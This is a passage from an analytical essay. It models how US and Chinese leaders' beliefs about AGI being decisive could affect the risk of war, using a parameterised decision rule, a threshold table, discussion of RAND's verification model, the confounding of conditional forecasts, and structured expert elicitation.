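Burdette and Demelash judge the overall probability of war and say how beliefs affect it, but put no numbers on either. Rendall and colleagues think AGI's effect on international relations is very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond. The race models by Abraham and colleagues and by Root produce equilibria rather than probabilities of war.

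In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon ask when two states can restrain themselves if neither can observe whether the other is complying. In their model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Sytsma and Moon find that verification becomes less effective as the rivals believe AGI is nearer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but not cheating aimed at getting AGI first.

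Sytsma and Moon don't estimate war risk, but their model matters for the illustration. In the rule above, expecting AGI soon can raise r but has no other effect. In their model, it also weakens the main alternative to an attack, an agreement that both sides can check. A fuller version of the rule would therefore count an alarming forecast twice, as a reason to attack and as a reason to distrust the agreement.

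RAND's Breakwater game has so far produced only hypotheses. The closest thing to an experiment is the small forum survey described earlier, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, but it collected forecasts of cooperation rather than war.

#### Asking forecasters directly

An obvious next step would be to ask forecasters how likely war is if Chinese leaders come to believe AGI is decisive, and how likely it is if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found them significantly worse on conditional questions like this one. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below top human forecasters.

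Even two perfect conditional forecasts could mislead, because they don't show whether leaders' beliefs affect the risk of war. Suppose relations between the two countries are as likely to be tense as calm. In tense times, Chinese leaders have a 60% chance of becoming convinced about AGI, and war has a 10% chance. In calm times, the figures are 20% and 1%. Belief has no effect on war in this example. Yet the chance of war is about 8% if leaders are convinced and 4% if they aren't, because convinced leaders are usually found in tense times. Both forecasts would be correct, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from them that calming Beijing about AGI would halve the risk.

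### Can a modeller get any answer?

The rule has five unobservable inputs for each leader, so a critic can say that it only restates the modeller's opinion in numbers. With a mean belief of 0.4 about the stakes, a modeller who chooses r = 0.3, e = 0.3 and C = 20 finds no chance that the leader crosses the threshold, while one who chooses r = 0.8, e = 0.7 and C = 5 finds a 99% chance. Neither set of values is absurd. Reporting a result as "48%" rather than "perhaps" makes the problem worse, because readers may mistake the percentage for a measurement.

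I think this objection invalidates any single number from the model, including the ones above, but it weakens the thresholds less. The rough ranges given earlier for the end of 2026 were 5–30% for Washington's belief that China would be first and 50–90% for Beijing's belief that the United States would be first. For the belief about stakes, they were 10–60% in Washington and 5–50% in Beijing. With e still at 0.5 and L at 100, an attack could be worth at most 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 9 to Washington and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 22.5 to Beijing.

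| Cost the leader expects from attacking | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Attack is worthwhile | Attack is worthwhile |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | Depends on its beliefs | Attack is worthwhile |
| 1.25 to 9 | Depends on its beliefs | Depends on its beliefs |
| 9 to 22.5 | Waits | Depends on its beliefs |
| Above 22.5 | Waits | Waits |

This table requires only the ranges, not a beta distribution. If an open strike's expected loss to Beijing is above 22.5, Xi's beliefs about AGI don't affect the answer as long as they fall within those ranges. With the nuclear losses used earlier, the expected loss is above 22.5 if Beijing sees more than a 3.5% chance of a nuclear exchange. For a covert operation with an expected loss of 3, beliefs about AGI matter in both capitals, and better evidence about them would be worth gathering.

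The table can still be wrong. If leaders were certain that an attack would work, the two upper limits would double to 18 and 45. More seriously, the table applies only while nobody has AGI, because Washington's range is for the chance of China getting AGI first. Once the United States had AGI, the relevant belief would be the chance of China catching up, which American leaders might put at 90%. If they also expected to lose the full 100 if China caught up, an attack could be worth up to 27 to Washington, more than to Beijing. They would probably expect to lose less, since parity is better than defeat.

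A forecaster who leaves out leaders' beliefs about AGI and estimates war risk from past wars, or from missile counts and trade figures, still assumes something about how leaders will react to AGI. Usually the assumption is that they will react as they did to earlier technologies. That might be right, but readers can't challenge the assumption if the forecaster doesn't state it.

Modellers can make their ranges less arbitrary by collecting them from other people before running the model. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy spent three hours estimating the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. They followed the IDEA protocol, in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates in private. Their average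 estimate was 34%. The organisers had defined a government-led project as one that the government can start and stop and whose final model it acquires.

The same procedure could produce ranges for r, s and C, but participants couldn't check their judgement in the same way. Events will eventually show whether a government project built that AI, but not whether Xi, in 2026, gave AGI a 35% chance of being decisive. Experts could therefore misjudge leaders' beliefs for years without finding out, and agreement among them would be weak evidence that the range is right. Organisers could partly address this by adding questions that will have known answers, such as whether Beijing will move its largest data centres underground by 2028, and giving slightly more weight to the experts who do well on them.
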